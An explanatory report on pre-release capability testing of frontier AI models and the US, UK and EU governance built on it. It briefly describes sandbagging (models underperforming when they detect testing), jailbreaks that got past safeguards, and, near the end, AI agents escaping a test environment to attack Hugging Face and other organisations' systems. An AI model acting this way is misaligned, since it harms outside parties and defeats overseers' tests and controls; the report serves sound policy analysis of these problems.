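# Capability tests before AI model releases: how governance depends on them and what happens when the results cannot be interpreted

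## What is a capability evaluation before release, and how is its result read?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its time. Before releasing one, its developer tests what the model can do at its best in fields where high ability could help someone cause serious harm, and sometimes lets outside bodies test it too. These tests are called capability evaluations. Propensity evaluations instead measure what a model tends to do, such as deceiving users or breaking rules. Developers usually report the results of both in a system card, a document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

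A developer that finds its model very good at hacking may train it to refuse certain requests, restrict access or hold back the release, and some company policies and laws impose duties based on test results. These responses depend on someone being able to interpret the results, which became difficult in 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, posted on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models. It could no longer argue that Astra lacked such capabilities, though it had not shown that Astra had them.

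### What evaluators test, and who they are

Much of the testing covers three fields. In cyber security, evaluators check whether a model can find weaknesses in software, write code that exploits them, and combine these steps to attack a network. In biology and chemistry, they check how much a model would help someone make a weapon. They usually measure uplift, which is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. The third field is AI research, where the worry is that systems able to improve their successors would advance faster than people can oversee them.

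Evaluators use stand-ins to test these abilities because they can't test a model on a real hospital network or pathogen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one of them, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from the data company Scale AI and the US government's evaluators. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them in training.

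Developers run many evaluations in-house. External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test the model or examine the developer's safety claims. Only a few dozen exist worldwide, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has also disclosed that its access to unreleased models and subsidised computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Apollo Research, in London, specialises in testing for deception. Irregular, a security company, tests hacking skills.

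The UK and US governments each have their own evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built progressively harder hacking tests since 2023, starting with chat questions and advancing to simulated networks. It describes the simulated networks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an April 2026 post about a model developed by Anthropic. The US evaluator is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the renamed centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

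The American centre is poorly equipped for the job. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research. It may not have stopped entirely, since NIST still lists work on Chinese models as recent as GLM-5.3, which came out in August 2026.

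### From a threat to a decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what a test has to assume. It describes four steps: work out how an AI system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, try to get the model to do them, and act if it succeeds. The measurement can be split into seven linked parts. The first three assumptions in the table come from the paper, and the others extend its reasoning.

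| Link | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Evaluators list the ways in which a model could cause serious harm | The list omits nothing that an attacker, or the model itself, would find |
| Proxy task | Evaluators build a safe, measurable stand-in for each harmful act | Any model that can do the harmful act can also do the stand-in |
| Elicitation | Evaluators draw out the model's best performance with prompts, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | No relevant attacker, and no model acting on its own, could get much more out of it |
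| Runs | The model attempts each task several times | The attempts are numerous enough to reveal a low success rate |
| Score | Evaluators count the successes | A success reflects the skill, and no leaked answer or shortcut |
| Threshold | Evaluators compare the score with a capability threshold, the level at which a company framework or a law requires stronger safeguards | The score and the threshold concern the same ability |
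| Decision | The developer releases, restricts or withholds the model | The tested model is the one people will use, and the test came early enough |

The first assumption is easier to defend for human misuse than for harm by a model that acts on its own. Evaluators working with specialists may be able to think of whatever a criminal would, though a hostile state is a harder case. Barnett and Thiergart are much less hopeful about a model acting on its own, because it may notice ways to cause harm that no human has considered.

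A test just before release can prevent misuse by the public, but it comes too late if the danger lies in training the model or using it inside the company. Developers therefore also look for precursor capabilities, which are weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. But nobody can guarantee that the skills will appear in that order or with enough time between them.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions and defend them before outside experts, and to halt development if the defence fails. They also believe that nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions, so their proposal, taken literally, would stop work on any high-risk model. The list is useful even to readers who reject that conclusion, because it shows where a given result is likely to be unreliable.

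### Why failing a test proves less than passing one

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but concluding from a failure that a model lacks a capability requires an inference. The rule-out argument infers that a model is below a threshold because it failed tests that a dangerous model would pass. This assumes that a model capable of the harm would also be capable of the proxy task, and that evaluators would have seen the capability if the model had it.

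The second premise fails when elicitation is weak. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common class of flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model a better harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions during a test. The rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Treating the first result as the model's ceiling would have understated its ability by a factor of 14.

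Computing budget has a similar effect. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI says it limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) per task in its suite of shorter hacking tasks. The cap keeps results comparable from year to year, but AISI acknowledges that they understate what the models can do. On its larger network simulations, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit.

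The result also depends on whether the model performs as well as it can. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal is scored as a failure, so serious misuse testing needs a version without that training or with fewer restrictions. OpenAI notes that its published cyber results for Astra come from a special form of access and do not describe the default version. A model might also underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, if it can detect that it is being tested. Fine-tuning may overcome this where humans have correct answers to train on, but it does not help with skills that no human has.

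Barnett and Thiergart conclude from this that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. For misuse, though, a release decision requires only an estimate of how much an attacker could get out of the model, as they partly concede. An evaluator with fine-tuning access, fewer restrictions and a large budget should get more out of it than most criminals who rent access through a monitored service. That advantage disappears once the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public or stolen. If the concern is a model pursuing its own aims, there is no human attacker to outperform, and the model's repeated failure on tests is much weaker evidence that it lacks a capability. Propensity tests have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

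### False negatives and false positives

A false negative occurs when an evaluation places a model below a threshold that it meets, which can lead to the release of a dangerous model without safeguards. A false positive occurs when an evaluation places a model above a threshold that it does not reach, which can delay or restrict a useful model. Moving the pass mark makes one error less likely but the other more likely, so reducing both requires a better test.

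A model can fail a test of one skill because the test also requires another. "Cooling Tower", one of AISI's two cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack), focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it in April 2026. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model, had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

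Proxies can also err in the other direction, by being easier than the real task. AISI's ranges begin with the attacker already inside the network, contain no human defenders and impose no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, but that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

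*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, concludes that relevant tests now probably need live defenders. Such tests cost much more to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are, so readers need to know that too.

A high score can also mislead if the model has seen the test material before. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about this contamination, which the score alone could not rule out, so it built a new set from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. Astra still did far better on the new set than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory alone does not explain its skill.

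### What ten attempts prove

AISI's other range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

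The increase from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 in 10 may be due to chance. If a checkpoint's attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the exact 95% interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. These intervals overlap widely, but overlap alone does not settle whether the checkpoints differ. In a direct comparison of the counts (Fisher's exact test, two-sided), a gap at least this wide would occur about 37% of the time if the checkpoints were equally able.

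The newer checkpoint was probably better, but the case for this rests on other evidence, including its completion of Cooling Tower. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cyber tests and placed the later version roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It also found that commentators had been arguing about two different models. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill, but the version that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April was much stronger. AISI's first published result therefore described a weaker model than the one already in use.

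For a rule-out argument the awkward case is a run of pure failures. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving gives the highest rate still compatible with the failures, a one-sided 95% bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 10 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 26%. After 50 straight failures the bound is about 6%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can try repeatedly. At 5% per attempt, 50 independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success.

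More runs are expensive when each may use 100 million tokens, and they reduce only the statistical uncertainty in the result. A thousand failures in a poor harness show that the model rarely succeeds in that harness, but it might still succeed in a better one.

### When a result is interpretable

A result is interpretable if informed readers who know how evaluators produced it would draw roughly the same conclusion about whether the model has crossed the threshold. Interpretability is separate from precision. Three successes in ten attempts is a very imprecise measurement, but if the threshold is the ability to take over a small undefended network at all, every reader will agree that the model has crossed it. If the threshold were success in at least half of all attempts, careful readers could disagree, because the interval of 7% to 65% includes 50%. If the threshold concerned well-defended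 networks, more runs on The Last Ones would not help, because that range has no defenders.

The readers in this definition also need to know how the number was produced. AISI published the number of attempts, the token budget and the defences that its ranges lack. Without those details, the 30% figure would have supported none of the reasoning above. Developers often disclose less, and NPR found that system cards can give little detail about how their results were obtained.

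## How do voluntary testing and company risk tiers use the results?

American and British government evaluators test unreleased models only when developers let them. The effect of their results therefore depends on who sees them and what the developer has promised to do in response.

### American testing by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The agreements let the institute test new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. That October, Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute and its British counterpart had tested it before release, but they published the findings, their first joint evaluation, about four weeks afterward, in November. Publicly known jailbreaks (techniques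 for bypassing a model's safeguards) worked in most of the American safeguard tests, and the model stayed on sale.

In February 2025 the institute authorised Scale AI to test models on its behalf, which opened voluntary evaluation to smaller developers. A developer could have a model tested once and then choose whether to share the results with the institutes, so governments might never see unfavourable ones.

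The terms changed again in May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. Evaluators from across government may take part and can test in classified settings. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST expected the agreements to inform the government and encourage voluntary product improvements, but it claimed no power to delay a release.

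Little of this work now reaches the public. Chris Fall, the director who welcomed the May agreements, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In August Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others hope closeness to the president will bring the centre more money.

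A June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the security agencies a larger role. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or permit.

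The government therefore has a capability threshold, but outsiders don't know where it is. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* reported in September that the framework had not been released. Manheim acknowledges in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that there is a good reason to keep test questions secret, but keeping the threshold and outcomes secret creates a different problem. If the government never announces that a model is covered, the public cannot tell whether the model scored below the threshold or its developer never submitted it.

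MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would make the reviews compulsory, introduced by members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first deploying it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to examine the model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying it. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The bill is still in committee.

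### Britain's access narrows

AISI also relies on voluntary access, but it regularly publishes what it finds. In September 2026 the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico story summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems first, and called this its policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

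Anthropic had already declined to give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, reported two such refusals by Anthropic within a month. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

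The American request is about the order of testing, so AISI may still receive the models later. But a late start could leave it too little time to influence a release, and the public would see the results later.

### A test report takes Claude Fable 5 offline

Voluntary agreements do not prevent a government from using other powers. Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for selected cyber defenders. Three days later the US government placed export controls on both, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

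The government issued the order in response to a report by Amazon researchers who had tested Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers found prompts that got past the safeguards and led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but disputed its importance. In a statement on the day of the suspension, which Willison (2026) reproduced, it said other models offered the same level of capability. In its later tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 also found the flaws Fable 5 had identified. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If these comparisons are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they could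 not get elsewhere. However, the comparisons come from Anthropic, whose product was off the market, and they cover only the behaviour in Amazon's report.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

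The case showed that no agreed scale existed for judging such a finding. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they unlock, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily someone could find the technique. The Amazon finding would score low on added capability by Anthropic's reading, since weaker models did the same work. A government that considered only whether the safeguards had failed would find the same evidence more alarming.

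### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, but its chief executive attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

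The signatories promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, particularly in cyber security, biology and chemistry. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and so will an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members will receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

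The external auditor's task is to judge whether the company's controls work, not to measure what a model can do. An auditor could report that a company's monitoring runs as designed even if the capability tests are too weak to detect a dangerous skill. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The accord also sets no capability threshold, so two companies could get the same test result and respond differently while both kept their promises.

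Three federal agencies later issued some guidance, on 16 October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises their ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents take significant unauthorised actions during training or testing. The agencies recommend that developers have outside evaluators assess their controls. They also recommend that developers start or resume training runs, evaluations and deployments only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, which leaves the decision with the company. In November AP reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance with the accord.

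### What the companies promise themselves

The main developers have written their own rules for responding to test results. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. These policies sort models into risk tiers, each with its own duties. A model that crosses a capability threshold moves into a tier that requires stronger safeguards. Each company can revise its policy, and people inside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

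| | Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | Significant help in making novel chemical or biological weapons | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help ("Critical" in cyber security) | Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
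| Evidence | Test results and other evidence, argued together in a Risk Report | Automated tests with indicative scores, followed by deeper studies where needed | Early-warning tests with alert scores set below the threshold |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| What follows | Stronger safeguards, with a pause no longer guaranteed if they are not ready | Safeguards before deployment at the "High" level, and during development as well at "Critical" | A response plan, and a reviewed safety case before release |
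| If the evidence is inconclusive | The Risk Report weighs it; earlier versions required Anthropic to assume that the model had crossed | The advisory group can ask for more study, and leaders can apply safeguards as a precaution | The gap between alert score and threshold gives a margin for error |

Each threshold describes what a model could do in the world, so someone has to judge whether its test scores show that capability. OpenAI's "Critical" definition leaves room for disagreement. Irregular never saw Astra break into a fully hardened target, but whether the model meets the definition depends partly on how strong a system's defences must be to count as hardened, and more test runs would not settle that. OpenAI may also change its thresholds. Axios (August 2026), in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face", reported that the company planned new rules after its agents attacked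 another AI company.

Google DeepMind tries to allow for uncertainty by setting alert scores that a model should reach before it reaches a threshold. This is meant to leave the company time to prepare a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The margin helps only if capability grows slowly enough between tests, because a large jump could take a model past both the alert score and the threshold at once.

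Anthropic used to have the strictest rule for unclear results. Before version 3.0, it had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. It had also promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 weakened that promise. Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

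Anthropic gave ambiguous test results as one reason for the rewrite. Its models had come close to some thresholds, and its evaluators could not say with confidence whether the models had crossed them. The company could add safeguards to its own models in response, but the results were too weak to persuade the rest of the industry to act as well. Anthropic also worried that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would determine the pace of development.

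That worry is reasonable, but the new condition removes the promise when outsiders most need to rely on it, which is when a company is in a close race. Pausing would then set the company back much more than if it were far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception that allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

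### Does testing help if nobody has to act on it?

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations do more harm than good. Evaluators assume that rules will force companies to accept outside audits and to respond when the results are alarming. Alfour says no such rules exist and that, as far as he knows, no outside evaluation has ever blocked, delayed or restricted a model before deployment. He thinks the money and talent that go into evaluations would do more good in campaigns for binding law.

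The suspension of Fable 5 only partly answers him. An outside test did lead to a model's removal from the market, but only after its release. The researchers worked for another technology company, and the government acted under export controls that were not designed for judging test results. The episode shows that a government can act within days of a launch, but not that evaluators can count on one to do so.

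Alfour also objects to where testing places the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how likely this is, so he believes companies should have to prove their work is safe before they continue. Evaluators instead let development continue by default until someone demonstrates a danger. This means a poor test benefits the developer, because a model's failure on a test is only weak evidence that it lacks the skill. One reader who replied to Alfour added that even accurate reassuring results can do harm, because someone who hears that today's model cannot yet cause a certain catastrophe may put off preparing for the next model.

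Alfour also doubts that evaluators are independent. Developers decide whether an evaluator gets access, when it starts and what it must keep confidential. Insiders have told him that they cannot criticise the companies publicly for fear of losing access, and he lists staff who have moved between developers and evaluators. AP also reports that the largest companies can limit outside evaluators' access or skip their evaluations entirely.

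Several people who replied to Alfour see evaluations as groundwork for regulation, because lawmakers can more easily require a test that already exists. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill lends this argument some support, since its compulsory 30-day review resembles the voluntary one in the June executive order. One respondent compared AI with medicines in the United States, where manufacturers did not have to prove both safety and efficacy until 1962, after a public scandal and decades of weaker rules. That respondent also said that Alfour was wrong about the law, citing statutes in the European Union, California and New York, and credited evaluators with helping to get such rules passed.

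The replies were less convincing on independence. One critic noted that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee, and argued that people should judge evaluators by their decisions. Alfour answered that personal ties still count as evidence, because institutions often conceal their decisions or take a long time to document them. He has a point, because the public can judge evaluators by their decisions only if it can see them, and confidentiality terms can prevent that.

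Manheim defends testing on separate grounds, though he agrees with Alfour that information has no value, in the formal sense, if it changes nobody's actions. He wants company policies or laws to determine what firms must do with a result. But he thinks abandoning evaluations would make policy worse, because governments will make decisions about AI anyway and would rely on impressions without them. In his view, people who confidently named tasks AI would never do and people who expected superhuman general AI by now both ignore imperfect but useful evidence.

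He argues that even a bad evaluation can be informative if its readers know who ran it, what they did and which version of the model they tested. Government officials may have those details for the classified American tests, but the public does not.

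## Which legal duties depend on capability results?

Some binding rules do exist, as Alfour's critic correctly said. A law can use capability to decide which models it covers, require developers to test for capability, or attach consequences to the test results. It may do one of these without the others. For example, a law may cover a developer because of its computing power and revenue, and require it to run tests, without obliging it to hold back a release because of any result.

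### How a model comes under the EU's stricter rules

The EU AI Act imposes some duties on all general-purpose models and further duties on those "with systemic risk", meaning that their abilities or reach could cause harm on a large scale. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this group if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools that include benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

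Under that wording alone, someone would have to compare benchmark results for every new model. Article 51 avoids most of this work by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can estimate the number of operations from its hardware and training time before anyone has tested the model. The article names no benchmark and sets no pass mark. The Commission can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks as technology develops, but the threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026.

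The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the law concentrates on the leading models because they advance the state of the art and may bring new risks. It adds that some less advanced models may also pose systemic risks because of their reach or the software that developers build around them.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the argument must draw on the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

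A provider above the threshold has to show that its model is an exception, so ambiguous test results count against the provider. Anthropic's policy before version 3.0 also put the burden of proof on the company.

Below the threshold there is no such presumption, so the Commission must justify designating a model. The European Union's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, computing power, input and output types, and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. Another criterion covers benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including how autonomous the model is and how well it learns new tasks. The annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so the Commission could still designate a model with a weak benchmark result if other criteria supported the decision.

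Suppose two models have the same unclear results, but one took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and the other took 8 × 10^24. The extra duties apply to the first model unless its provider can successfully argue against them, and they probably don't apply to the second unless the Commission acts.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A test on which the leading models already score close to the maximum would not be a strong predictor. But a recital only guides how courts and officials read the Act's articles, so a provider would not break the law by citing a poor benchmark in its arguments.

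### What developers must measure under the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article gives little detail on how to do this.

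The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of that detail. The Code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

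Signatories must set their own criteria for whether a risk is acceptable. These criteria must take the form of risk tiers for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Each set of tiers must describe capabilities in measurable terms and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories write the tiers, decide which are acceptable, and must justify both choices.

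It must also leave a safety margin when it applies them. The margin has to allow for several kinds of error:

- The model may improve after the assessment, for example through better tools.
- Evaluators may have failed to draw out its full ability, or similar assessments may have been wrong in the past.
- Users may get around the safeguards.

The Code calls for an "appropriate" margin but gives no formula for its size. If a model fails all ten attempts at a dangerous task, the result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. A cautious developer could plan as though the model succeeded a quarter of the time, while another could treat the ten failures as reassuring and add only a small allowance. The second developer would find it harder to defend its margin as appropriate, but the Code contains no figure that would show the margin was too small.

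A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. An unclear result therefore doesn't permit release, because the developer must still determine that the risks are acceptable. However, the developer makes that determination itself, using tiers and a margin it set.

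The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can check the developer's reasoning in a document called the Model Report. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests and drew out the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, or more if the office asks, and describe the conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold. With this material, an outside expert could often tell whether a low score reflects low ability or a badly run test, but the public may see only a summary.

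Developers need not submit the report to the AI Office until they place the model on the market. The office may let a developer acting in good faith submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided that the developer sends an interim report without delay. Under the Code, the office can therefore question a release decision, but developers do not need its approval before release.

After release, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for the model's safety. One of the Code's examples is a development that weakens the tests' external validity, meaning how well they predict behaviour outside the test setting. Later evidence that a model could recognise a test might therefore require an update, even if the result looked clear at launch.

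### Where a benchmark score can switch off a duty

Benchmark scores have their most direct effect under the Code in its rules on "similarly safe or safer" models, which spare developers from repeating work for a model that adds no material risk. The developer compares the new model with a reference model of its choice whose risks it has already found acceptable.

The new model has to meet three conditions for the risk in question. It must not introduce a materially different scenario for causing harm. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error or minor gains that add no material risk. And the developer must not know of any other difference, such as a change in architecture or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

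If the model qualifies, the developer does not have to bring in external evaluators for that risk. It may also skip some later reporting and access duties. A benchmark result can therefore determine whether anyone outside the company tests a model before release, though only together with the other two conditions.

Saturation would weaken this comparison, because both models could score 99% on a test even if one were much more capable. The Code partly guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wider safety margin where measurements are uncertain. It also requires the developer to have detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its weights unless the developer built it, so the developer normally cannot use a rival's closed model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

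A second exemption, based on a looser comparison, lifts the Code's security duties for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But the Code does not specify which capabilities count or how to compare two models when one is better at hacking and the other at biology.

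### The duty to use external evaluators

Signatories must have both their own staff and qualified independent external evaluators test a model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The external evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management. This rule could be hard to apply, since METR's subsidised computing might count as financial dependence.

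One other exception applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite starting early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may then continue without them, but must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With only a few dozen external evaluators in the world, some developers might need this exception. In effect, the Code requires a larger safety margin when a test is missing, but again lets the developer decide how large.

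### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its work on testing models.

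Attention then turned to accidents during testing. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic later reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. On 14 October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

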